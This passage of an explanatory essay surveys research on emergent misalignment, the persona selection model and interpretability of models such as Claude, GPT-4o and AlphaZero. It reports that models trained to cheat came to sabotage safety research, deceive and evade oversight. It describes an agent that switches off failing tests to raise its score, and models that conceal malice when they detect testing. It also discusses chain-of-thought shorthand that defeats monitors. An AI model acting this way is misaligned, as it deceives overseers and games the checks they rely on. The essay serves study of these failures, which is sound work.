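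Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly. The calculation would make malice almost certain after a few thousand examples, but real models trained on bad advice still answer most unrelated questions acceptably. Marks and colleagues also think it somewhat too strong to say that later training only updates probabilities in this way.

### What models learn from bad code

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that something like this does happen. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

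In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models and trained a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. They asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean better alignment.

| Model | Before this training | After secure code | After insecure code |
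|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered every model's score a great deal. But Alibaba's Qwen3 also lost 11 points after training on secure code, about a third of what it lost after insecure code. Some of the damage can therefore come from the extra training itself.

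If researchers train a model on the same insecure code but have the user ask for insecure code in the requests, the broad misalignment doesn't appear. This is hard to explain if bad code simply damages a model, because the code is the same in both cases. The persona selection model predicts this result, since supplying insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice. Anthropic compares it to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

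Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This fits the idea that the model adopts a character, since someone who gives absurd advice may be joking.

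Wang and colleagues got similar results from reinforcement learning, where the model had no bad answers to copy and only received a higher score for being wrong. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training drew on a representation of malice the model already had. A "bad boy" persona appeared in some of the models' chains of thought.

The evidence is less consistent for more realistic misbehaviour. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but that asking for the cheating during training prevented these effects. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The results may differ partly because of definitions, since Wang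 and colleagues didn't count a wish for more power as misalignment unless it was malicious or illegal.

In an experiment unrelated to morality, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For instance, it said that the United States had 38 states. The only obvious link between the bird names and the number of states is that the same sort of person would have used those names and believed that number.

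### Looking for the character inside the network

If training selects from characters that a network has already learned, researchers should be able to find traces of those characters inside it. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first one's activity into separate features, and found 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 that had become most active in the misaligned versions, then strengthened each one in the original model to test its effect.

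Ten features had especially strong effects, and the "toxic persona" feature had the strongest. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. This suggests that the bad code brought out something the network had learned from human writing.

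The result also holds outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Training on harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same fields. In Gemma 3, a Google model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62% without any training on bad advice. Only a fifth of the features they tried had such an effect, but random features almost never did.

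Researchers can also look for a trait without a sparse autoencoder. Chen and colleagues recorded a network's activity when it displayed a trait such as "evil" and when it didn't, and subtracted one average from the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes this difference as a "persona vector":

*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

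Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of *v* to the network's activity, or weaken it by subtracting one. They can also watch for *v* during training as a warning that the trait is growing. Chen and colleagues found that the same vectors were involved whether a model picked up a trait from instructions or from training. This fits the claim that training selects characters much as a well-written prompt does.

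Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that they call the Assistant Axis. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful human professionals, and pushing a model towards the other end makes it respond as if it were not an AI assistant. The axis already exists before post-training. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved the model away from the Assistant's end without researchers pushing it, and it then behaved less like an assistant.

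These experiments are good evidence that human characters influence what models do, but they can't rule out other influences. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those formed later, in which case researchers would find mostly the familiar parts. Vetter and colleagues, for example, picked their features by hand from descriptions that mentioned things like deception or sarcasm, while most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection to alignment. A truly alien feature would probably have been hard to describe, so they would have been unlikely to pick it.

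### Characters that don't hold together

If bad training selects a malicious character, we might expect the character to be malicious in every way, including how it describes itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026). They trained copies of one Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

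Copies trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice chose the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials. Copies trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned AI every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. For the copy trained on security advice, the worst of ten answers to each question was harmful 97% of the time. When the copies had to pick out their own answers from a pair, the one trained on insecure code recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones.

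We can easily find a human character to fit each group, with a villain who admits it for the first and a hypocrite for the second. But the persona selection model doesn't predict which training will produce which character. Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model's harmful behaviour and its description of itself correspond to nearly independent patterns of activity. The behaviour and the description may therefore be separate, with no single character who is lying about himself.

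Costa and Vicente suggest that bad training also damages a network's ability to play characters. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, ten times per question. GPT-4o originally chose an extreme answer 19% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. All the models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person. Their general knowledge didn't measurably decline, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

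These models had become worse at writing any character, which is a different failure from picking a worse one. An author who replaces the hero with a villain can still write the villain convincingly. Training on secure code also caused much of the inconsistency, so the harmful content explains only part of it. Both failures could happen at once, and Costa and Vicente think they do.

### Could the persona selection model be wrong?

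Some chatbot behaviour isn't much like that of any human character. Models that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its chain of thought that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct after all.

Marks and colleagues explain these cases by imagining a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature, but in either case is still trying to write a character. An author who used the digits to send coded messages would be doing something different. Marks and colleagues think strange mistakes usually have one of the first two explanations. For 3 + 5, they suggest that the network has learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable, and also that it tends to answer "no" to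 simple questions about sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. The network then fails to combine the two.

Some strings of near-gibberish can also make a model comply with harmful requests. No sensible character would find them persuasive, so Marks and colleagues compare using them to getting the author drunk.

Each explanation is plausible, but together they make the theory hard to refute. Humanlike behaviour counts as support, and any other behaviour can be explained as a failed attempt at it. One critic made a similar complaint about the theory's successes. If training on insecure code hadn't made models malicious, supporters could have said they expected that result because most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but careless.

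A defender replied that the training examples looked much worse than ordinary carelessness. By his estimate, about a sixth of them gave everyone full access to a file for no apparent reason. The critic still thought many programmers are careless enough to do this, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

Our table of three characters shows why this is difficult to settle. If careless programmers added flaws as often as malicious ones, no number of examples would favour malice over carelessness. So the theory gives a definite prediction only if someone has first worked out which sorts of people write which sorts of things. Researchers could measure how often traits occur together in pre-training text, then write down their predictions before they train anything.

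Researchers could also check whether the strange mistakes come from a lack of ability. If so, the mistakes should become rarer as models improve, and they shouldn't serve any purpose. A very capable model whose "mistakes" regularly helped it avoid retraining would be a serious problem for the theory.

Marks and colleagues came close to predicting one finding. They expected models to pick up ideas about how an AI behaves from stories such as those about HAL 9000 and the Terminator. For example, when researchers began Claude Opus 4's chain of thought with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, it completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard goal for rogue AIs in thought experiments and one that its training almost certainly never rewarded. Tice and colleagues (2026) then tested the idea directly by adding more descriptions of AI to pre-training text. The finished assistant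 behaved worse when the added text described AI behaving badly, and better when it described AI behaving well. The first draft of *The Persona Selection Model* predates that result, although Anthropic was already training models on stories about admirable AIs.

Stories about ordinary villains seem to matter less. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same material did. The persona selection model can explain this, because a murderous answer from the Assistant is evidence about the Assistant's character in a way that a story about a murderer isn't. But Vetter and colleagues couldn't rule out that the difference came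 from something about AI-written prose that has little to do with character.

### From masked monster to operating system

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network might influence what it does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities without committing to any.

| View | Whose aims guide the AI's behaviour? | Would understanding the Assistant be enough? |
|---|---|---|
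| Masked monster | The network's own, possibly alien | No |
| Unfaithful actor | Those of another humanlike character who is playing the Assistant | No |
| Router | Partly those of a mechanism that chooses between characters | Not entirely |
| Story | The Assistant's, but a plot may change them | Not entirely |
| Operating system | The Assistant's | Yes |

On the operating-system view, the network is a neutral simulator. Like the laws of physics, it has no goals of its own that it could use the Assistant to pursue. Developers may have added something like a filter to block certain content, but nothing with goals.

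The router is the least familiar of these and perhaps the most instructive. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn a router that switches from Alice to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob doesn't know who won, so the system deceives people even though neither character lies. Searching the character's psychology for signs of lying might well find nothing.

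The story view has a similar problem. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a mild chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord. A neural network might generate the same kind of plot for its Assistant, and the Assistant could be fully sincere at first.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think characters might explain nearly everything an AI does. First, post-training may mostly bring out what a network can already do. Second, a network that can already play thousands of characters with goals doesn't need a new way of pursuing goals. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs in different animals instead of producing each limb from scratch.

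But networks can learn to pursue goals without any characters to imitate. In 2017, researchers used reinforcement learning, with no human games, to train networks to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human. The evidence on how much language models learn in post-training is mixed. One group found that they struggle to learn unfamiliar codes, while another found that small models seem to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Researchers comparing networks before and after post-training have found a few new features, less than 1% of the total in one case.

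We can also look at what a network does when it isn't writing the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format. It treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. If a monster had been waiting for a chance to take off its mask, the network would presumably have done something else.

Another experiment's result fits less well with the idea of a neutral simulator. In the prompt, a user says that the Assistant must solve a pleasant problem about dice if a coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The user tosses the coin, and the network has to complete the user's sentence about how it landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads an 88% chance and tails 1%. Over 50 versions of the prompt, including some in which tails led to the pleasant task, it still gave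 a higher chance to the side that led to the pleasant task. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

A pure predictor should have no preference about a coin, so post-training must have changed more than what the Assistant says. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned that outcomes in these conversations tend to match them. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles which explanation is right. But even if the network does have preferences of its own here, they match the Assistant's, including its dislike of poisoning people, which isn't what the cartoon of a masked monster suggests.

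### What hard training can do to a good character

Besides rewarding good behaviour, developers can rely on what a model learned in pre-training, either by adding carefully written material or by focusing the model on the well-behaved part of what it has read. Pachocki mentions the persona selection model as an example of this second method, but thinks it doesn't hold up well under further training. If developers train a well-intentioned model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to adjust its intentions to fit whatever achieves those goals.

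For example, a developer might reward an agent for getting programs to pass their tests. The agent starts with the character of a careful engineer. One test keeps failing, and in some attempts the agent reasons that the test must be faulty and that switching it off would save the user trouble. Those attempts score well, so training strengthens that way of reasoning. After thousands of such tasks, the agent may still write about care and helpfulness but always conclude that these require whatever raises the score. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

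This is a serious objection to relying on a good persona, but it isn't evidence for a monster. Motivated reasoning is a human failing, and many people have talked themselves into fraud through steps that each seemed reasonable. A persona that goes wrong this way may still be understandable as a character, though no longer the one its developers chose.

A bat's wing and a whale's flipper, however, evolved from the same forelimb but have very different uses. With enough training, the Assistant could similarly develop goals and habits unlike those of anyone in the pre-training text, even if it never stopped being the Assistant. Knowledge of human characters would then be a poor guide to its behavior.

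Marks and colleagues also expect that more post-training will make models more likely to have aims that don't come from any character. They hadn't noticed the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025, when companies greatly increased this training, but they call this an intuitive impression. They published their paper in February 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents may have had a good character that gave way under pressure, or their character may have had little influence from the start. Investigators would need to compare the agents with earlier versions of the same model to tell which.

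### What each picture recommends

Developers who believed in the masked monster wouldn't expect much from training a model to be more polite. Politeness would improve the mask and make problems harder to notice. These developers would do better to examine the network's activity, test what it does when it seems to think nobody is watching, and limit what it can access.

The persona selection model implies that, during training, developers should also judge an answer by what it suggests about the speaker. Suppose a company has given its chatbot confidential instructions. If a user asks about them, the chatbot could say that it has none or that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie, and rewarding it may teach the network that the Assistant is a liar. Training a warm, expressive Assistant to deny that it has emotions could have a similar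 effect, because we'd suspect a person who talked that way of hiding something.

If training is likely to reward some bad behaviour anyway, developers can ask for that behaviour in the prompt so that it is weaker evidence about the Assistant's character. They can also train the network on better examples of AI. Anthropic sees Claude's constitution partly as a way to do this, because it describes a kind of character that is rare in fiction, such as an AI that's comfortable with being switched off. Marks and colleagues also recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because a network trained on stories about mistreated servants may produce an Assistant that wants revenge.

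Experiments support some of this advice better than the rest. Several groups have shown that asking a model for bad behaviour changes what it learns from that behaviour, and Tice and colleagues have tested the effect of stories about AI. The advice about emotions and resentment comes mostly from extending the theory.

Whichever picture is right, developers shouldn't rely on a model's description of itself. Three of the six misaligned models that Weckauff and colleagues trained would have passed a test that asked whether they were aligned. Asking each question once isn't enough either, since all six gave harmful answers to many more of the questions when they had ten attempts.

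Developers may be able to repair a bad persona with little additional training. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by training a model on insecure code by training it further on just 200 harmless examples. But they had caused the problem themselves and knew which questions would reveal it. An agent that has learned to reason its way around good principles might answer those questions well both before and after the repair.

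## Looking inside: sums in a language model and chess ideas in AlphaZero

A model's descriptions of its own character and of how it did a sum are both unreliable. Researchers can check its description of the sum by examining activity inside the network while it works. This also lets them test the claim that AI thinks in ways foreign to us, and they have done so with two very different systems. Claude learned first from human writing, so we'd expect to find much human thought in it. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, was given the rules but never saw a human game, and it learned by playing against itself.

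### Two routes to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each unit of a neural network tends to do several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret, so they trained a substitute that imitates part of the network using 30 million features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. For a given prompt, they traced how these features strengthened or weakened each other to produce an answer. The resulting diagram describes the substitute, so they tested it by suppressing some of the features in the real model and checking whether its answer changed as expected from the diagram.

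The researchers first looked at how Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". A person would probably take the same two steps, though Claude also had a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

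Addition was less familiar. To add 36 and 59, a child learns to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. Claude uses two routes at the same time:

1. On the rough route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.
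3. Later features combine the two results into 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

Claude never carries the 1 when it adds, but some of its method resembles what people do. Many people know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, and a shopper might check a bill by rounding the prices and then looking at the last digits.

The two methods can also produce the same wrong answer. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its rough estimate. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the right answer, but an estimate of 89 gives 85. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85. Someone who saw only the answers, right or wrong, might conclude that the model and the child add the same way.

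The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe sums by imitating descriptions in its training text, while it learned to do sums because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. Nothing made the description match the method, so Claude could give a false account of itself, one closer to how people add, without any wish to deceive.

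### Clocks and months

Other language models also add in unusual ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, a method called the "Clock" algorithm.

A clock face with ten hours instead of twelve shows how this works. Each hour is a turn of 36°, so 6 is a turn of 216° and 9 is a turn of 324°. Together they make 540°, or one and a half turns, which leaves the hand pointing at 5, the last digit of 15. This requires no carrying, and the height on the staircase can record roughly how large the number is.

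Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, looked at how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. A person might count forward, or picture the months in a circle and see that February is opposite August. Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 back into February. This method lets the model use the same machinery for several tasks that involve addition, though it seems roundabout for this one.

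Claude reuses its machinery too. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Few readers would notice the sum involved, which is that the volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998.

These methods are unlike the way people describe doing arithmetic, but that comparison isn't quite right because it sets the machinery inside a network against what people learn at school and report about themselves. Brain cells don't carry the 1 in any obvious sense either, and a full description of how they add 36 and 59 might seem just as odd. The experiments are strong evidence that a language model's method can differ from the explanation it gives. They are weaker evidence that its method differs from ours when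 both are described at the same level of detail.

### The same idea in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It mostly used the same features for "small" and "opposite" in all three languages, along with others that represented the language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified diagrams. A separate idea of size for each language would have been stranger than anything in Claude's arithmetic.

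The researchers could change each part of the question separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", and when they replaced the features for the language, it answered the same question in the new language.

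These experiments go further than Huh and colleagues' comparisons of representations, because they show that the model uses the shared concept to produce its answer. But the researchers had to make the synonym features unnaturally active, at six times their level in the original prompt. English was also the model's default in some ways, since the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese. If that trend continues, more capable models may be easier to understand in this respect.

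### What a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a newer paper from Anthropic, examines which of a model's many internal representations the model can put into words. It starts from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes at once and that we become aware of something only when it enters a shared "workspace" that the other processes can read. For example, a cook can tell you what she plans to buy for dinner but not how her eyes recognised the onion.

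To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the network's activity at one layer would affect the words the model writes, both immediately and later. They calculated this over a thousand samples of text and took the average:

*J* = average of (change in the final layer's activity ÷ change in this layer's activity).

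They multiply the activity *h* at that layer by *J* and then by *W*, the table of numbers the model normally uses to turn its final activity into a score for each word. Apart from some rescaling, the word scores are therefore *WJh*. The highest scores go to words that this activity generally makes the model more likely to use. Averaging matters because, in a single text, activity could lead to a word for reasons specific to that text.

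When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. While it counted, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". None of these was the word it was about to write.

The representations the lens can find are a small part of the model's activity. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in this part, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked this part, Claude still wrote fluently and interacted normally, but it struggled with more complicated reasoning. The arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku may belong to the larger part that a model can't report, which would help explain its schoolbook answer. Researchers would have to test this directly.

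So a network designed very differently from a brain may have developed a somewhat similar division of labour. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, examined the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They questioned one of Anthropic's researchers while the work was in progress, and the company revised its report partly in response. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the likeness is incomplete, because the brain's workspace depends on signals that go back and forth between regions, while information in a transformer passes through the layers in one direction. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the lens, concludes that the results don't settle the question.

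The lens also found "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. In some alignment tests it found "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised it was being tested. When the researchers removed those representations, the model showed some malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. Like the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, these are signs of trouble that a person can easily understand.

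### Odd words in a chain of thought

The lens turns hidden activity into ordinary words, but reasoning models sometimes use such words in ways that people can't follow. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published excerpts from the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "watchers" kept appearing where they made little sense in English.

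People disagree about whether the model has developed a private shorthand in which these words have new meanings, or whether they are verbal habits that serve no purpose. Since OpenAI mainly rewarded results, training would have strengthened any harmless habit that appeared in successful attempts. Researchers could test this by deleting the words or replacing them with synonyms. If the model's answers got worse in consistent ways, the words probably serve a purpose.

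If a model wrote its chain of thought in a private shorthand, that wouldn't show that its thinking was alien. Doctors' notes are often unreadable to patients, but doctors still think like other people. The shorthand would still be a problem for chain-of-thought monitoring, because a monitor has to be able to read the reasoning.

### What the tools leave out

Researchers who look inside a model mostly report the parts they could understand. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, which they call a "biased sample", and even those examples explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

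Suppose researchers try 100 prompts and understand the model's method on 25 of them, and the method looks humanlike on 20 of those. The share of humanlike methods across all 100 prompts could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 75 are humanlike, to 95%, if all of them are. The 80% rate among the prompts they understood may not hold for the rest. These numbers are invented, but the real proportion is just as uncertain if strange methods are harder to understand than familiar ones, which seems likely.

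The Jacobian lens is even more selective, because it can only return words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. If Claude had a concept that no human language has a word for, the lens would miss it or show the nearest words we have. Gurnee and colleagues also found that its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Removing the representations it finds changes what the model does, so the words aren't just an artefact of the tool. But we can't use them to measure how much of the network's activity has no corresponding words.

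The choice of examples can also make a model seem stranger than it is. Lindsey and colleagues focused on interesting mechanisms and left out many "boring" ones, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. People are also more likely to repeat a story about a peculiar way of adding than one about an ordinary way of reaching the answer "Austin". The researchers describe AI as similar to our own intelligence in some ways but "entirely alien" in others, though "unfamiliar" would fit their examples better.

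They are more cautious about safety. If a search with their current tools found nothing dangerous in a model, they would consider this only slight evidence that the model was safe, because such a search has a good chance of missing a problem.

### Chess ideas without human games

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations AlphaZero's network formed during training. We would expect very few such correspondences if a mind's concepts depended mainly on its history. A likely reason for them is that people and AlphaZero were trying to win the same game, and the same features of a position help both win.

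AlphaZero also plays better than any human, so it may have ideas that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract some of them in four steps:

1. They took positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it considered and rejected.
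2. They searched for a pattern *v* in the network's activity that was at least as strong in the preferred sequence at every step. If *z*⁺ is the activity in the preferred sequence and *z*⁻ is the activity in a rejected one, this means *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻. Among the patterns that passed, they chose the simplest. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
3. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in such positions. They kept the concept if training on examples helped this student with new ones.
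4. They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived. Many of the rejected candidates were probably ideas that people already had, or applied to only one position, so their removal doesn't show that they were beyond human understanding. Passing the fourth step doesn't prove that a concept is new, because a concept missing from the researchers' sample of human games might still be known to some players.

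In one example, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so the extra move is useful even though it looks pointless. White can later give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved.

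Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness and when a sacrifice may be worthwhile, but the way AlphaZero combined these ideas surprised them. A grandmaster called part of another plan from the same concept "not natural".

### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four of the world's best chess players. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, which the researchers never named or explained. The players first attempted a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves for them, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

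| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the concepts, the same on three and worse on two. In one failure, which concerned playing for space while behind in material, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected it in a similar position afterwards.

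Schut and colleagues present this only as a proof of concept, because so few people took part. They also note that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, without grasping the particular concepts. The experiment with the AI student guarded against a similar problem by teaching another student with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had no such comparison group. Adding one would have made the result much more convincing, although it would be hard to find more players that strong who had the time.

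Still, the study is an encouraging sign that people can learn from an unfamiliar mind. The grandmasters seem to have learned something just by studying examples from a system that had no human teachers and shared no language with them. But they were ideal students, and the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable, so most people might learn much less from most of what AlphaZero knows.

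The study is less encouraging about steering, because chess has a fixed goal and a clear score. The grandmasters knew that AlphaZero was playing to win, so when it made a strange move, they could ask how the move helped and test their answer by playing on. Suppose instead that an AI running a company recommends selling its most profitable factory. The sale might help the owners in a way they don't yet see, or the AI might be pursuing something they don't want. The owners have no agreed score that covers everything they care about, and they can't test the recommendation by playing out the next ten years first. The study shows that people can learn new ways to reach a goal they already share with a machine, but it doesn't show how to discover a goal they don't share.

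Some of AlphaZero's unusual habits come simply from what its developers rewarded. A human who is winning often simplifies the position to finish quickly and avoid mistakes. AlphaZero sometimes chooses a slow win because its training didn't penalize taking longer. It also looks for the best move against a perfect opponent, while a human might choose a slightly worse move that a tired opponent is likely to answer badly.

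### Foreign methods and unfamiliar uses

Claude's arithmetic is strange because it uses an unfamiliar method to get a familiar result. AlphaZero's chess is strange in another way, since it uses concepts that chess players already have, such as space and king safety, in ways that surprise those players.

For steering an AI system, how it uses a concept usually matters more than the method behind the concept. Claude adds without carrying the 1, which does no harm as long as the sum is right. A system that has all the usual concepts but gives them the wrong role in its decisions is more likely to cause trouble.

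Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. When someone asked the model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for the biases of reward models were active in every conversation the model had as the Assistant, whatever the subject. Soup, chocolate and pleasing an examiner are all familiar to humans, so someone looking only for concepts that no human has would have missed the problem.

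The method matters when developers want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't tested. The model could have chosen chocolate because it was using information about reward models' biases, or because training had made adding chocolate to recipes a habit. The first would be more worrying, since it could affect answers on any subject. The researchers found that both contributed, which they couldn't have learned from the answer alone. The habit was the stronger influence, but suppressing the features for reward-model biases still changed the answer to "vegetables".

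Developers may also be able to change how a model uses the concepts it has. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted, though they hadn't trained it to. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active inside it in those situations, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This is unusually direct evidence that the concepts a model can talk about affect what it does. Developers would still need to check how the model used these concepts, because it could also use the concept of honesty to deceive people.

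## The approaching alien civilisation and the claim that steering is urgent

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell asks readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30–50 years. In Time's retelling, the aliens get an automatic reply that begins, "Humanity is currently out of office." The scenario concerns minds that have not yet arrived, whereas the experiments on Claude and AlphaZero concern minds that researchers can already study.

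Russell is criticising humanity's reply to the aliens. He doesn't need to say what the aliens want or how they think, because a sensible government would prepare for such powerful visitors even if they were probably friendly. Of the five claims people make when they call AI alien, he uses only the one about power, and he adds the complaint that people are doing too little to prepare.

### A warning about power

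Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the "godfather of AI" for his work on neural networks, has made similar comparisons for years. In 2023, he told The Spectator it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised it "because they speak very good English". According to Keen On's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, he thinks we should be as worried as if we had spotted an invasion fleet through a telescope. In October 2026, he warned that "we only have a couple of years to adapt", as quoted in Constantin's (2026) *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. He was still talking about alien beings a month later, in Kennedy's (2026) *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* for Channel 4 News.

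Hinton makes the same point without aliens when he compares AI and humans to adults and three-year-olds, as Heren reports for the radio station LBC. An adult could easily persuade a group of three-year-olds to hand over power by promising them a week of free candy. Adults and toddlers have the same kind of mind, and many adults love toddlers, so the example depends entirely on the difference in ability.

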